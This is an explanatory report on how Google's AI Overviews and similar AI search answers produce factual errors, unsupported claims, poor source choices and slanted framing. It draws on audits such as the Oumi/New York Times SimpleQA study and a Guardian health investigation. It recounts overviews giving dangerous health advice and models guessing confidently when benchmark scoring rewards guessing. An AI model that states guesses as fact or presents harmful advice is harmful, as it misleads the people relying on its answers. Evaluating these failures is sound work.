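# Errors and biased source selection in AI-generated search answers, and how default display spreads them

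## How AI search answers are produced and shown

An AI search answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a search query, using pages retrieved from the web. Google's version, the AI Overview, appears above the ranked links on the ordinary results page without the user having to ask for it. Google launched it in the United States in May 2024 and now offers it in nearly every country. OpenAI and the search company Perplexity produce similar answers, but in products that people must choose to open.

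Search engines answered questions on the results page before AI Overviews existed. The closest predecessor, the featured snippet, is a box above the links that contains a passage copied from a single web page, with a link to that page. If the passage is wrong, the reader can see which outside author wrote it. In an AI Overview, the model writes new sentences, usually drawing on several pages, so the text has no outside author and may appear nowhere else on the web.

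### Language models and grounding

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next fragment is, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats. The likelihoods come from training, in which engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Given only a question about lawns, a model answers from whatever those numbers preserve of the gardening pages in its training text. It has no page to cite, and nothing published after its training can affect the answer.

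In grounding, a search system first fetches relevant pages, and the model then writes from their contents as well as from the query. In its guidance for website owners, Google treats grounding as another name for retrieval-augmented generation and says it is meant to improve quality, accuracy and freshness.

The model still writes one likely fragment after another. Retrieved text makes a faithful sentence much more likely, but the model can combine two pages about different things, omit a qualification, or fill a gap with something from its training. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), an outside audit of the system, cites earlier research showing that grounding answers in retrieved text does not eliminate invented statements or bad citations.

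### One query, from the search box to the page

Google does not show an AI overview for every search. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that an overview should add something to what the results page would offer anyway, and that Google should have high confidence in its quality. An overview is less likely for highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, for breaking news, and for "data voids", which are searches for which the web holds little good material. Google's *AI features and your website* adds that overviews "often don't trigger". Xu and colleagues ran trending US queries in spring 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them, and far more often for queries phrased as questions. A query like Google's own example, "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", is therefore more likely than most to get one.

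It is not clear when Google decides whether to show an AI Overview. On seven results pages, Xu and colleagues found a message, hidden from the user, saying that an AI Overview was not available for the search. This may mean that Google sometimes starts generating an overview and then withholds it.

If an overview is to appear, the model may next write some queries of its own, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about lawn weeds, Google's examples are simultaneous searches for "best herbicides for lawns", ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said on the podcast *Search Off the Record* that the software splits the query, collects results for each part and merges them into one answer, according to Search Engine Journal. Part of the answer may therefore rest on pages found through a search the user never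 typed. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches*, adds that the answer can combine material from one weak sub-query with material from two strong ones without flagging the weak one.

Google searches its index, a stored record of the web, for each query and selects pages with the ranking systems it uses for ordinary results. A page is eligible if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet of it, and if its site is included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. The model can also use the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

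It is unclear how closely this retrieval matches an ordinary search, at least for AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search page. Google has not confirmed whether AI Mode bases its answers on the live index or on FastSearch, a system known from US antitrust filings. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, FastSearch returns results more quickly than fully ranked Search but at lower quality.

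Only some of the retrieved pages then shape the answer. Google says its systems "review the specific information" from the pages and generate a response, but it does not say how many pages the model receives, how much of each it receives, or why one good page is used over another.

Google writes the answers with a version of Gemini, its family of language models, that it has customised for Search. The company has described part of this customisation for AI Mode. It uses reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model towards the ones that score well, to reward statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the input.

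Xu and colleagues take the links beside the text to be designed so that a reader can trace every claim to a specific retrieved source. Google describes them more loosely, saying that the links lead to pages that "support the information" and that its models continue to identify supporting pages while generating the response. A link beside a sentence could therefore lead to the page the sentence came from, or to a page found later that seemed to match it. Readers cannot tell which, and auditors have had to measure whether the linked pages support the sentences.

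The last step is placing the overview on the results page. Xu and colleagues describe overviews as appearing above every other result, and in some layouts above or alongside Google's own advertisements. Google shows only the start of long overviews and hides the rest behind a "Show more" button, which the researchers' software had to press to collect the full text. 9to5Google (2024) observed at launch that overviews push the ordinary links down, sometimes entirely out of view.

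### Answers by default and answers by choice

Default display means showing an AI search answer unless the user acts to avoid it. Google's AI Overviews are the clearest example, because they can appear in any ordinary Google search and no setting turns them off. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* classes them as a core feature of Search, like knowledge panels (the fact boxes about a person or place). Google instead offers a "Web" filter that shows only links, but users can select it only after performing a search, when an overview may already have appeared.

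Users of AI Mode, ChatGPT Search (the web-searching side of OpenAI's chatbot) and Perplexity normally seek out the AI answer. These systems work in broadly similar ways, retrieving pages, writing from them and citing them. Xu and colleagues suggest that people who open a chatbot know a machine is writing the reply, whereas many who see an AI Overview may not realise it. That is plausible, though an audit run by automated browsers could not test it.

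Findings about Google's AI Overviews do not automatically apply to its AI Mode, or vice versa. Google says the two may use different models and techniques, so their answers and links vary for the same query, and AI Mode writes an answer for far more queries.

AI Overviews and AI Mode are becoming less separate. In January 2026 Google began letting users ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview, which takes them into AI Mode. Attaching a photo or file to any Google search also opens AI Mode, according to *Google Search*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. When the assessment came out in July, users otherwise still had to click to enter AI Mode. By November, Haynes (2026) was describing AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as becoming one product in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. If they merge fully, AI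 Mode's conversational answers will also be shown by default.

### From the 2024 launch to late 2026

In May 2023, Google announced the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that became AI Overviews, which it released to US users a year later. Within days, people were sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks, based on a satirical article, and using glue to keep cheese on pizza, apparently based on a forum joke. About two weeks after the launch, Google published a post titled *AI Overviews* that reported more than a dozen technical changes in response. Several changed when overviews appear, by improving the detection of nonsensical queries and restricting overviews where they had not proved helpful. Others limited the use of satire and of user-generated content that could mislead.

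Google still kept expanding AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues cite a count of seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025, which must include territories. Popular Science's *Google is expanding AI search, whether you like it or not* reports that early in 2025 Google also opened the feature to teenagers and to people not signed in to an account, and began showing overviews more often for some kinds of query. Google counted more than a billion users in March 2025 and more than two billion that July, and the figure was above 2.5 billion a month by June 2026. People presumably count as users if they search for something and are shown an overview, so these numbers measure exposure and are weak evidence of demand.

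Google has changed the model behind AI Overviews several times. The overviews ran on Gemini 2.0 in early 2025. In November of that year, Google began sending the most difficult questions to Gemini 3 through a router, software that assigns each query to a model, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. Gemini 3 became the default for all overviews worldwide on 27 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026).

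Google followed the same pattern with the next generation of models. On 12 November 2026, it made Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a model built for speed, the default in AI Mode and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions, according to Southern's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (2026). By 3 December, paying subscribers could use a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, in AI Mode, according to Schwartz's *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (2026). Google's statement about Hydrogen does not name the model that writes ordinary AI Overviews, which are the ones most people see.

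An error rate applies only to the model that was running during the test, and Xu and colleagues collected their answers in March and April 2026, before Hydrogen arrived. The newer model may well do better, but Google published no accuracy figures with the change, as Owen notes, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

### Google's account and its limits

Google's description of its own system has stayed fairly constant. In a 2024 post, it wrote that AI Overviews show only information "backed up by top web results" and so generally do not "hallucinate" as other language-model products might. It said that errors usually come from misreading a query, misreading a nuance in the language of a web page, or a shortage of good material on the subject. The post also said that Google's tests found the overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, but it gave no figure for either. In July 2026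 a Google spokesperson rejected a study critical of the overviews' accuracy and told The Deep View that the Gemini models behind them "lead the industry in accuracy" (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). Google has been a little franker about AI Mode, which it concedes may in rare cases confidently present something inaccurate.

In the 2024 post, Google gave one hard number. It had found content-policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This number doesn't measure accuracy, because the policies concern material that is harmful or obscene, among other things, and an overview can get a date or a dosage wrong without violating any of them.

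The central claim, that the model does not make things up, is also limited to faithfulness to sources, and a faithful answer can still be absurd. Google explained the rocks episode by saying that the overview had "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites that dealt with the question. The phrase "top web results" is ambiguous too, because Google does not specify which ranking it means. With fan-out, a page can rank near the top for a sub-query that the model generated but be missing from the first page of results for the query that the user typed.

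Google describes in general terms when it withholds an AI overview but does not publish the criteria or thresholds. Xu and colleagues had to infer them by issuing 55,393 queries over 40 days, each from a fresh browser with no history, and recording which ones produced an overview. All the queries came from one location in Virginia, so the results describe the American version of the system.

Auditors also cannot see the sub-queries, the extracts the model receives, or any page it processes but does not cite. They can see the query, the finished answer and the links, and can download the linked pages, although those pages may have changed since the answer was generated or may block downloads. If a statement in an overview is missing from the cited page, auditors can record that, but only Google could determine whether the model fabricated it, reproduced it from training data or took it from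 an uncited page.

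## The types of error and how to tell them apart

Faithfulness to its sources is only one of the things an AI search answer can get wrong. There are four questions to ask of any such answer:

1. Is it true? A statement that is false of the world is a factual error, whatever the cited pages contain.
2. Do the cited pages support it? If they contradict a statement or do not contain it, the statement is an unsupported claim, even if it happens to be true.
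3. Were the pages well chosen? Any answer can rest on one bad page. If the pages behind many answers differ systematically from a stated standard, such as the ordinary results for the same queries, that is source-selection bias.
4. Is the whole fairly framed? Accurate statements can still give a slanted picture through emphasis, omission, order or a premise accepted from the query. This is biased framing.

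Truth and support are properties of individual statements, so auditors usually split an answer into atomic claims, each a single fact they can check separately. Source choice is a property of the list of cited pages, and framing is a property of the whole answer.

The questions also require different evidence. An auditor can judge support from the answer and the cited pages alone, so software can do it on a large scale. Judging truth requires independent knowledge of the subject. Judging framing requires a view of what the searcher needed to know, and reasonable people will often disagree about that.

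Xu and colleagues sort claims under five labels and count the first two as support. A claim is "clear" if a cited page states it outright and "vague" if a reader could infer it, like an end time for the 2026 Oscars that the pages gave only for the 2025 ceremony. It is "ambiguous" if the pages conflict, as when two of them dated the film *Good Grief* to different years. It is "incorrect" if a page contradicts it. For example, one overview said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A claim is "omitted" if no cited page mentions it, like the claim that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival.

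The last label means that the cited pages omit something the answer contains. It is easy to confuse with a misleading omission, which is something the answer leaves out. Xu and colleagues also compare each claim with all the cited pages together, so a claim can pass even if the link beside it leads to the wrong page.

### Where each failure arises

An answer can fail any one of these tests and pass the other three. For example, if a good encyclopedia misprints the year a bridge opened and Google's overview repeats the error, the overview is false, but it is faithful to a sensible source and fairly framed.

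Now suppose the year is right, but the model adds the bridge's length from its training data. The length is correct, but no cited page gives it. The only failure is in support, and it happens at the writing step. The same failure can happen when the system attaches links, if the model took the length from one page but the link leads to another that doesn't give it.

If the overview instead takes the correct year from a joke website, the only error is the choice of source. This error occurs during retrieval, perhaps through a sub-query the user never saw.

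Finally, the overview might report that the bridge passed its last inspection but omit that heavy lorries are no longer allowed to cross it. Every statement is true and every source is fine, but a lorry driver would be badly misled. Framing errors mostly arise when the model writes the answer, keeping some details and dropping others. They can also arise earlier, if the query contains a slanted premise, or later, if the warning sits below the "Show more" button.

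Factual errors can come from a false page, a misreading of a good page, or answering a question that has no answer. Good sources are not enough to prevent them. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely independent of how faithfully the overview reflected them.

### Four real cases

On 19 December 2025, before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua fought in Miami that day, researchers ran the trending query "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" and got an AI Overview that gave Paul as the winner. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, report that the overview cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, named Paul as the winner. Joshua won by knockout in the sixth round, according to Netflix Tudum's *Anthony Joshua Defeats Jake Paul by Sixth-Round Knockout* (2025).

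The claim was a factual error, and would have been one that afternoon even if Paul had later won. The choice of source was also bad. Support is harder to judge. The Facebook post supports the claim, so on a simple reading the overview passes. But if the other pages described the fight as upcoming, the right label is "ambiguous". The audit by Xu and colleagues would probably have counted the claim as unsupported, because their software does not read Facebook posts. Several steps seem to have failed. Google says it tries to avoid overviews for breaking news, yet it showed one here, and the overview repeated the query's false premise that somebody had already won.

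The other three cases are older. Memon and West, two researchers at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, recorded them between November 2023 and February 2024 and reported them in *Search engines post-ChatGPT* (2024). The two Google cases come from the Search Generative Experience, before it became AI Overviews. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes all three without dates, next to findings from 2025, so a reader could easily take them for errors of the current system. They are good examples of how answers fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often Google's answers fail now.

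On 22 November 2023 Memon and West searched for "problems with abort", deliberately mistyping "abortion". According to the AI-generated answer, which cited an article in The Texas Tribune, a study had found infection four times as common among women who had ended a pregnancy, and heavy bleeding after birth 2.4 times as common. The model had kept the numbers but swapped the two groups. In the article, the women at higher risk were those whose waters had broken too early and who waited instead of ending the pregnancy, "compared with women who terminated the pregnancy".

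This is the worst kind of unsupported claim because the cited page contradicts it. It is also a factual error because, according to the Tribune, the study found the opposite. The source was reasonable, although a medical page would have suited a general question better, and the failure was mainly in the writing. The spelling of the query also mattered. The query "problems with abortion" produced a sound answer with appropriate sources, while "problems with aborting pregnancy" produced no answer.

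The nicotine case, from 4 December 2023, is different. For the query "beneficial effects of nicotine", Google's system returned a list that included improved mood and improved concentration, citing an article about why smoking is addictive. Memon and West write that in both this case and the abortion case the search engine "manufactured information that did not exist". That seems wrong for nicotine, because the source does contain the benefits. The passage they quote begins "At first, nicotine improves mood and concentration" and goes on to relaxed muscles and reduced appetite. The list omitted "at first" and the next sentence, which describes changes in the brain and withdrawal.

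The nicotine answer passes on support, and probably on truth and source choice as well. It fails on framing because it accepts the query's premise and drops the half of the passage that complicates it. Aral and colleagues include the list among "troubling errors" without explaining the error, a common problem with framing failures, where no single line is wrong. The answer can be defended because the user asked for benefits, but it omits the full article's point that the early benefits lead into dependence.

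In the last case, Memon and West asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", a made-up theory bearing West's first name. Perplexity (on 18 January 2024) and Arc Search, another AI search product (on 15 February), both returned confident descriptions with what the two researchers call fake citations. Nearly everything in the descriptions was false. The error was to answer at all, since no real page could have supported an answer. Memon and West attribute this to the tendency of language models to guess where a traditional search engine would report no match.

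AI Overviews later failed in the same way. In a test described in Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, reporters searched for the meaning of "milk the thunder", which is not an idiom. The overview cited a page on English phrases that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but did not mention "milk the thunder". Because the page was real and on a related subject, the citation looked more reliable than it was. When the reporters repeated the search later, they got entirely different sources.

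### One answer, scored four ways

Real answers tend to contain several types of error at once, so an invented example is easier to score. Suppose someone searches for "swimming at Lake Orrin" and gets an overview of five short sentences. It cites two pages, one from the county that runs the lake and one from a hotel on the shore.

| Claim in the overview | Is it true? | Do the cited pages support it? |
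|---|---|---|
| The lake opened to swimmers in 1987. | Yes | Yes: the county's page gives the year |
| It is 12 metres deep at its deepest point. | Yes | No: neither page gives a depth |
| Lifeguards are on duty every day in summer. | No: the county cut them to weekends last year | Yes: the hotel's page still lists daily lifeguards |
| The water passed its bacteria test in June. | Yes | Yes: the county's page reports the result |
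| Entry is free. | No: it costs $5 | No: the county's page gives the price |

The overview scores three out of five for both truth and support. For source choice, suppose the standard is that a page's publisher has no commercial interest in attracting visitors. The county's page meets this standard and the hotel's does not, so the overview scores one out of two. For framing, suppose the county's page also says that the main beach has been closed since August because of toxic algae. The overview leaves this out, so it scores zero out of one.

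The accuracy score for this answer depends on what the checker counts. Three of the five claims are true and three are supported, so checking either truth or support alone gives 60%, but the two sets of claims are different. Only two claims, the opening year and the bacteria test, are both true and supported, so requiring both gives 40%. A stricter checker who gives no credit to any answer containing a false statement would score it zero.

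The figure also depends on how the checker splits the text. "Lifeguards are on duty every day in summer" could become two claims, that there are lifeguards in summer and that they work every day. Only the second is false, so the truth score rises to four out of six without any change to the answer. The problem also occurs in real audits. When Xu and colleagues checked their claim-splitting by hand on 100 overviews, they found that the software had produced 1,379 claims and missed another 273 facts.

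A percentage also doesn't reflect how much each claim matters. A wrong depth would harm almost nobody, but a family might rely on lifeguards being there. Nor does it account for omissions. If Google corrected the lifeguard and entry claims and found a page giving the depth, the overview would score five out of five for both truth and support, but the family would still drive to a closed beach because the overview doesn't mention the closure.

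### The hard cases

The answer gives the lake's depth correctly, but the linked pages don't support it, so this is an unsupported claim and not a factual error. It is still a problem, because the reader can't confirm the depth from the links, and a wrong depth would have looked exactly the same.

Audits wrongly count some claims as unsupported. Xu and colleagues found that overviews about the weather gave specific temperatures and wind speeds that the cited pages did not contain. Google had probably taken the figures from a live weather feed. The researchers' software downloaded the pages later, often after hours or days, and the forecasts had changed by then. Many of those claims may have been true and supported when the user saw them.

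The lifeguard claim is the opposite kind of error, a faithful summary of a false page. The software developer Simon Willison calls this weakness gullibility in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, and considers it a basic trait of all language models. Because the model invents nothing, the claim will pass a check against the sources, even though it is false and Google showed it to the reader.

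Whether the AI also chose a bad source depends on the page. A satirical Facebook account is an obviously bad authority on a boxing result, but often the page looks respectable. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Google's 2024 advice to eat rocks came from a satirical article that had ended up on the website of a geological software company. A rating of the whole website might well have missed the problem.

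Pictures raise the same difficulty. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes overviews in Google's image-search tool that repeated false captions from social media. One identified a plane in a video as the Air India aircraft that crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, but the footage showed a plane taking off from Heathrow a year earlier.

Leaving out the beach closure is a misleading omission, and splitting the answer into atomic claims cannot reveal it because there is no claim to check. Every short answer leaves out a lot, so the auditor needs a way to decide which omissions count. One workable test is whether a sensible searcher would act differently if the missing fact were added. The algae notice easily passes this test. If the missing fact was on a cited page, as with the algae and the nicotine withdrawal, the model left it out when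 writing the answer. If it was on none of the cited pages, retrieval is the more likely cause.

The test works less well for emphasis and order. Grossman and colleagues found overviews that opened with a yes or a no on questions such as whether armies should use robots. Such an overview might still set out both sides, and whether the opening makes it unfair is a matter of judgement. Other slants appear only when someone compares two answers. In January 2024 Memon and West asked Perplexity for gift ideas for a seven-year-old boy and then for a girl. It suggested science kits and outdoor toys for the boy, and crafts and soap-making for the girl. Neither list contains an error, and a parent who ran only one search would have had no reason to suspect a slant.

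### The two senses of "hallucination"

Writers on AI search often call all of this hallucination. The word has two main senses, a statement that is false and a statement that its sources do not support, and many writers switch between them. Aral and colleagues define hallucinations as "inaccurate and unsupported information", which combines the two. Memon and West acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted, and argue that a language model is always hallucinating, except when it reproduces its training text word for word, because it produces true and false sentences by the same process.

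That is a fair point about the mechanism, but it makes the word "hallucination" useless for telling good answers from bad ones. Memon and West have difficulty applying the term themselves. They don't call the abortion answer a hallucination, because the system had only taken real information out of context, but they note that other researchers would classify it as one.

The number of hallucinations in the Lake Orrin overview depends on the definition. If a hallucination is a false statement, there are two, about the lifeguards and the entry fee. If it is an unsupported statement, there are also two, about the depth and the entry fee. If it must be both false and unsupported, as a strict reading of Aral and colleagues suggests, only the statement about the entry fee qualifies. If either fault is enough, there are three, and on the view that models always hallucinate, there are five. None of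 these counts includes the closed beach.

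## Factual errors: how often and why

In a February 2026 test on hard trivia questions, about 9% of Google's AI Overviews gave the wrong answer. This is the best-known measurement of factual errors in AI search answers. It is decent evidence about that model on those questions, but much weaker evidence about ordinary searches.

### Where false statements come from

The most basic cause of factual errors is that language models guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

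Their explanation is partly mathematical. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has not absorbed a particular date can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier job of sorting statements into true and false, where half the statements are true and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if a statement counts as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that:

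error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, and δ is normally small after the initial training. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the others, so it sorts them no better than chance and gets half wrong. Doubling that rate gives one, so the model will get that birthday wrong almost every time it writes one. A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

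Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by not answering.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI. In the first results, GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and got 38% right and 61% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong, and left 35% unanswered. If only right answers count, GPT-4o scores higher, even though it made far more false statements. Wei and colleagues suggest deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine,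 guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search. Retrieval supplies a fact the model lacks if a fetched page contains it. If none does, the model again has to guess or report that it found nothing, unless Google withholds the overview.

The query can also mislead the model, as it did when people asked who had won a boxing match that had not yet happened. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured a related weakness with 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search logs. The AI answers on Baidu, Bing and Sogou were right more than 82% of the time when the true answer was yes, but less than 60% of the time when it was no. On the "no" questions, a simulated user who took the first clear yes or no from the ordinary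 ranked links was right only 32% to 45% of the time. The AI answers may therefore have inherited some of this bias from the web, where pages on whether a remedy works are perhaps more likely to come from people who think it does. The study did not test Google, and it used a language model to derive the "true" answers from web passages, so some of them are probably wrong.

Outdated material causes a different sort of error. A New York Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes a Toronto data analyst who asked Google in late 2025 when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the overview, there were "no credible reports" of his death. A Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding his death appeared just below it. Old pages or old training data could have produced this answer.

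Models can also combine facts about different people or things that share a name. A search for a common name returns pages about several people, and the model has to work out which person each sentence describes. One SimpleQA question asks for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán who was born in 1988. The question has to include a nationality, a sport and a birth year to identify one man, and few searchers type that much detail.

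When little has been written about something, each bad page matters more. This can be true even of minor details about famous subjects. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the next day. The overview cited three pages: a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

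Sometimes the model finds the right page but gets its content wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a search for the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. The overview drew on a suitable tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. Another overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of inductees, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

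The Yo-Yo Ma and Hulk Hogan answers don't fit the guessing explanation very well. "There is no record" is a factual claim, and here it was false, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. Training models to guess less might not prevent such errors and could even produce more of them.

### Oumi's test for The New York Times

Several of these examples come from a study by the AI startup Oumi. The New York Times asked Oumi to analyze AI Overviews with HallOumi, a model the company had built to check whether a text matches its sources. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method.

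Oumi's software typed SimpleQA questions into Google through an automated browser. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. Once one appeared, the software expanded it, took a screenshot and recorded the links. A text-recognition model turned the screenshot into text. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer, and HallOumi++, an improved version of Oumi's checker, compared every claim with the cited passages. Oumi's staff checked a small sample of the judgements by hand.

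Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%.

GPT-5 judged only whether the overview answered the question, so an overview that gave the right year but added false details could still count as correct. The share of overviews with at least one false statement could therefore be higher than 9%.

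The support check was strict in a different way, because Oumi compared claims only with the specific passages that many of Google's citation links point to. It dropped any answer that had other kinds of link. A claim could therefore fail even if the same page supported it two paragraphs further down. This may partly explain why Oumi found a third of claims unsupported, while Xu and colleagues, who used the full text of the cited pages, found 11%.

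In a hand check of 25 accurate overviews, Webb reports no false positives from the support checker and about 3% false negatives, but he gives no error rate for the model that judged correctness. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested the public version of HallOumi on 100 statements. Its results differed from those of human coders on 19, and in 16 of those cases the humans found support where HallOumi found none. Oumi used a newer version, which may be better, but 25 overviews are too few to show that.

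### What each percentage is a percentage of

Press reports of the study have mixed up its denominators, which differ a great deal.

| Result | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 91% correct with Gemini 3 | 1,609 overviews that Oumi analysed in detail |
| 39% correct and fully supported | The same 1,609 overviews (630 of them) |
| 52% correct, with at least one unsupported claim | The same 1,609 overviews (842 of them) |
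| 67% supported | 4,876 claims in those overviews |
| 37% with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3: correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 158 overviews from each model, for the same 158 queries |

Most reports give 4,326, which is the number of searches in each round, but Oumi could not analyse an overview for every search. Neither Webb nor the Times gives the number of overviews behind the 85% figure for Gemini 2.

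The Miami Herald reprint and The Decoder both misreport the comparison between models. They say that 37% of correct answers had incomplete support under Gemini 2 and 56% under Gemini 3, but according to Webb's diagram, those are shares of all 158 answers, right and wrong together. As shares of the correct answers alone, they are about 42% and 60%. The mistake is easy to miss because the reported 56% is close to the figure for the larger sample, where 842 of 1,472 correct answers, or 57%, contained an unsupported claim.

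The finding that support got worse with Gemini 3 is based on the 158 queries for which Oumi could reliably collect overviews and citations in both rounds. The rise of 19 percentage points in unsupported answers is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. But those queries may not be typical even of SimpleQA. On the same 158 queries, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight answers that could well be due to chance.

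### The dispute over SimpleQA

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". The company objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that its questions don't reflect what people search for, and that Oumi used one AI model to grade another.

SimpleQA contains some wrong answers. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, examined the answers that didn't match and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. If Google's overviews were right every time the benchmark was wrong, the true error rate in Oumi's test would be about 6% instead of 9%.

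Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google found more problems with the set and, in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it to 1,000 questions. They removed many near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. At a later stage they dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The rate in the full set is probably lower, because the researchers had by then favoured keeping questions that leading models got wrong. Those questions are more likely to have wrong reference answers, since a model that answers correctly is then marked wrong.

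Oumi replies that the choice hardly matters, because each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. Webb also asks, fairly, whether critics should have to test Google's product on Google's dataset. But the scores are similar partly because Google deliberately made the cleaned set harder, so they prove less than they seem to. Haas and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as they removed or corrected bad questions. They then discarded questions that every leading model answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6, close to the 55.1 on the original SimpleQA.

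The complaint that the questions are unrepresentative is stronger. Few people search for "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", one of SimpleQA's examples. Wei and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Deep View that Google's point was "somewhat valid", but defended outside testing as the way to avoid conflicts of interest.

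A fairer set of questions would not necessarily make Google look better. SimpleQA's questions are hard for a model working from memory, but Google's system can search. Every question has a single answer that at least two websites support, and for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions one of the sources was Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues also excluded questions whose answers might change, so the test would rarely catch errors like the one about Hulk Hogan's death. Many ordinary searches are easier than these questions, but many others are vaguer or about more recent or disputed topics, so the error rate for ordinary searches could be lower or higher than 9%.

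Google's testing suggests that search makes these questions easier. Without search, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, according to the Miami Herald reprint. If that test is comparable with Oumi's, search eliminated about two-thirds of the errors. But in *WildSEEK* (2026), a broader evaluation of how models handle requests for information, turning search on did not meaningfully improve factuality across models. Only Gemini 3.1 made a statistically significant gain, and it was small (0.049 on the factuality score). Search probably helps most with questions like those in SimpleQA, where a page states the answer outright.

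Using one AI model to grade another is a weakness, but it is the only practical way to check thousands of answers, and comparing a short answer with a reference is one of the easier tasks to automate. Oumi and Google both have a commercial interest in the result. Oumi sells tools for building checkers like HallOumi, and Webb's article offers readers free credits for Oumi's platform. Google has an interest in a low error rate and, as the computer scientist David Bader told The Deep View, has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own.

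9% looks like a reasonable estimate of Gemini 3's error rate on SimpleQA, though it is probably a little too high because of the faulty questions. The Times multiplied the rate by Google's search traffic to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which requires assumptions the test can't support.

### The Guardian's health investigation

A single overview is a poor guide to what other users see. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, and it advises auditors to run each query several times. Averaging over 1,609 answers can even out much of this variation, which an investigation that relies on examples cannot do.

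In January 2026, The Guardian published an investigation in which reporters ran health searches and showed the AI overviews to charities, medical experts and patient groups, according to Search Engine Journal. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another overview listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said some overviews on psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice".

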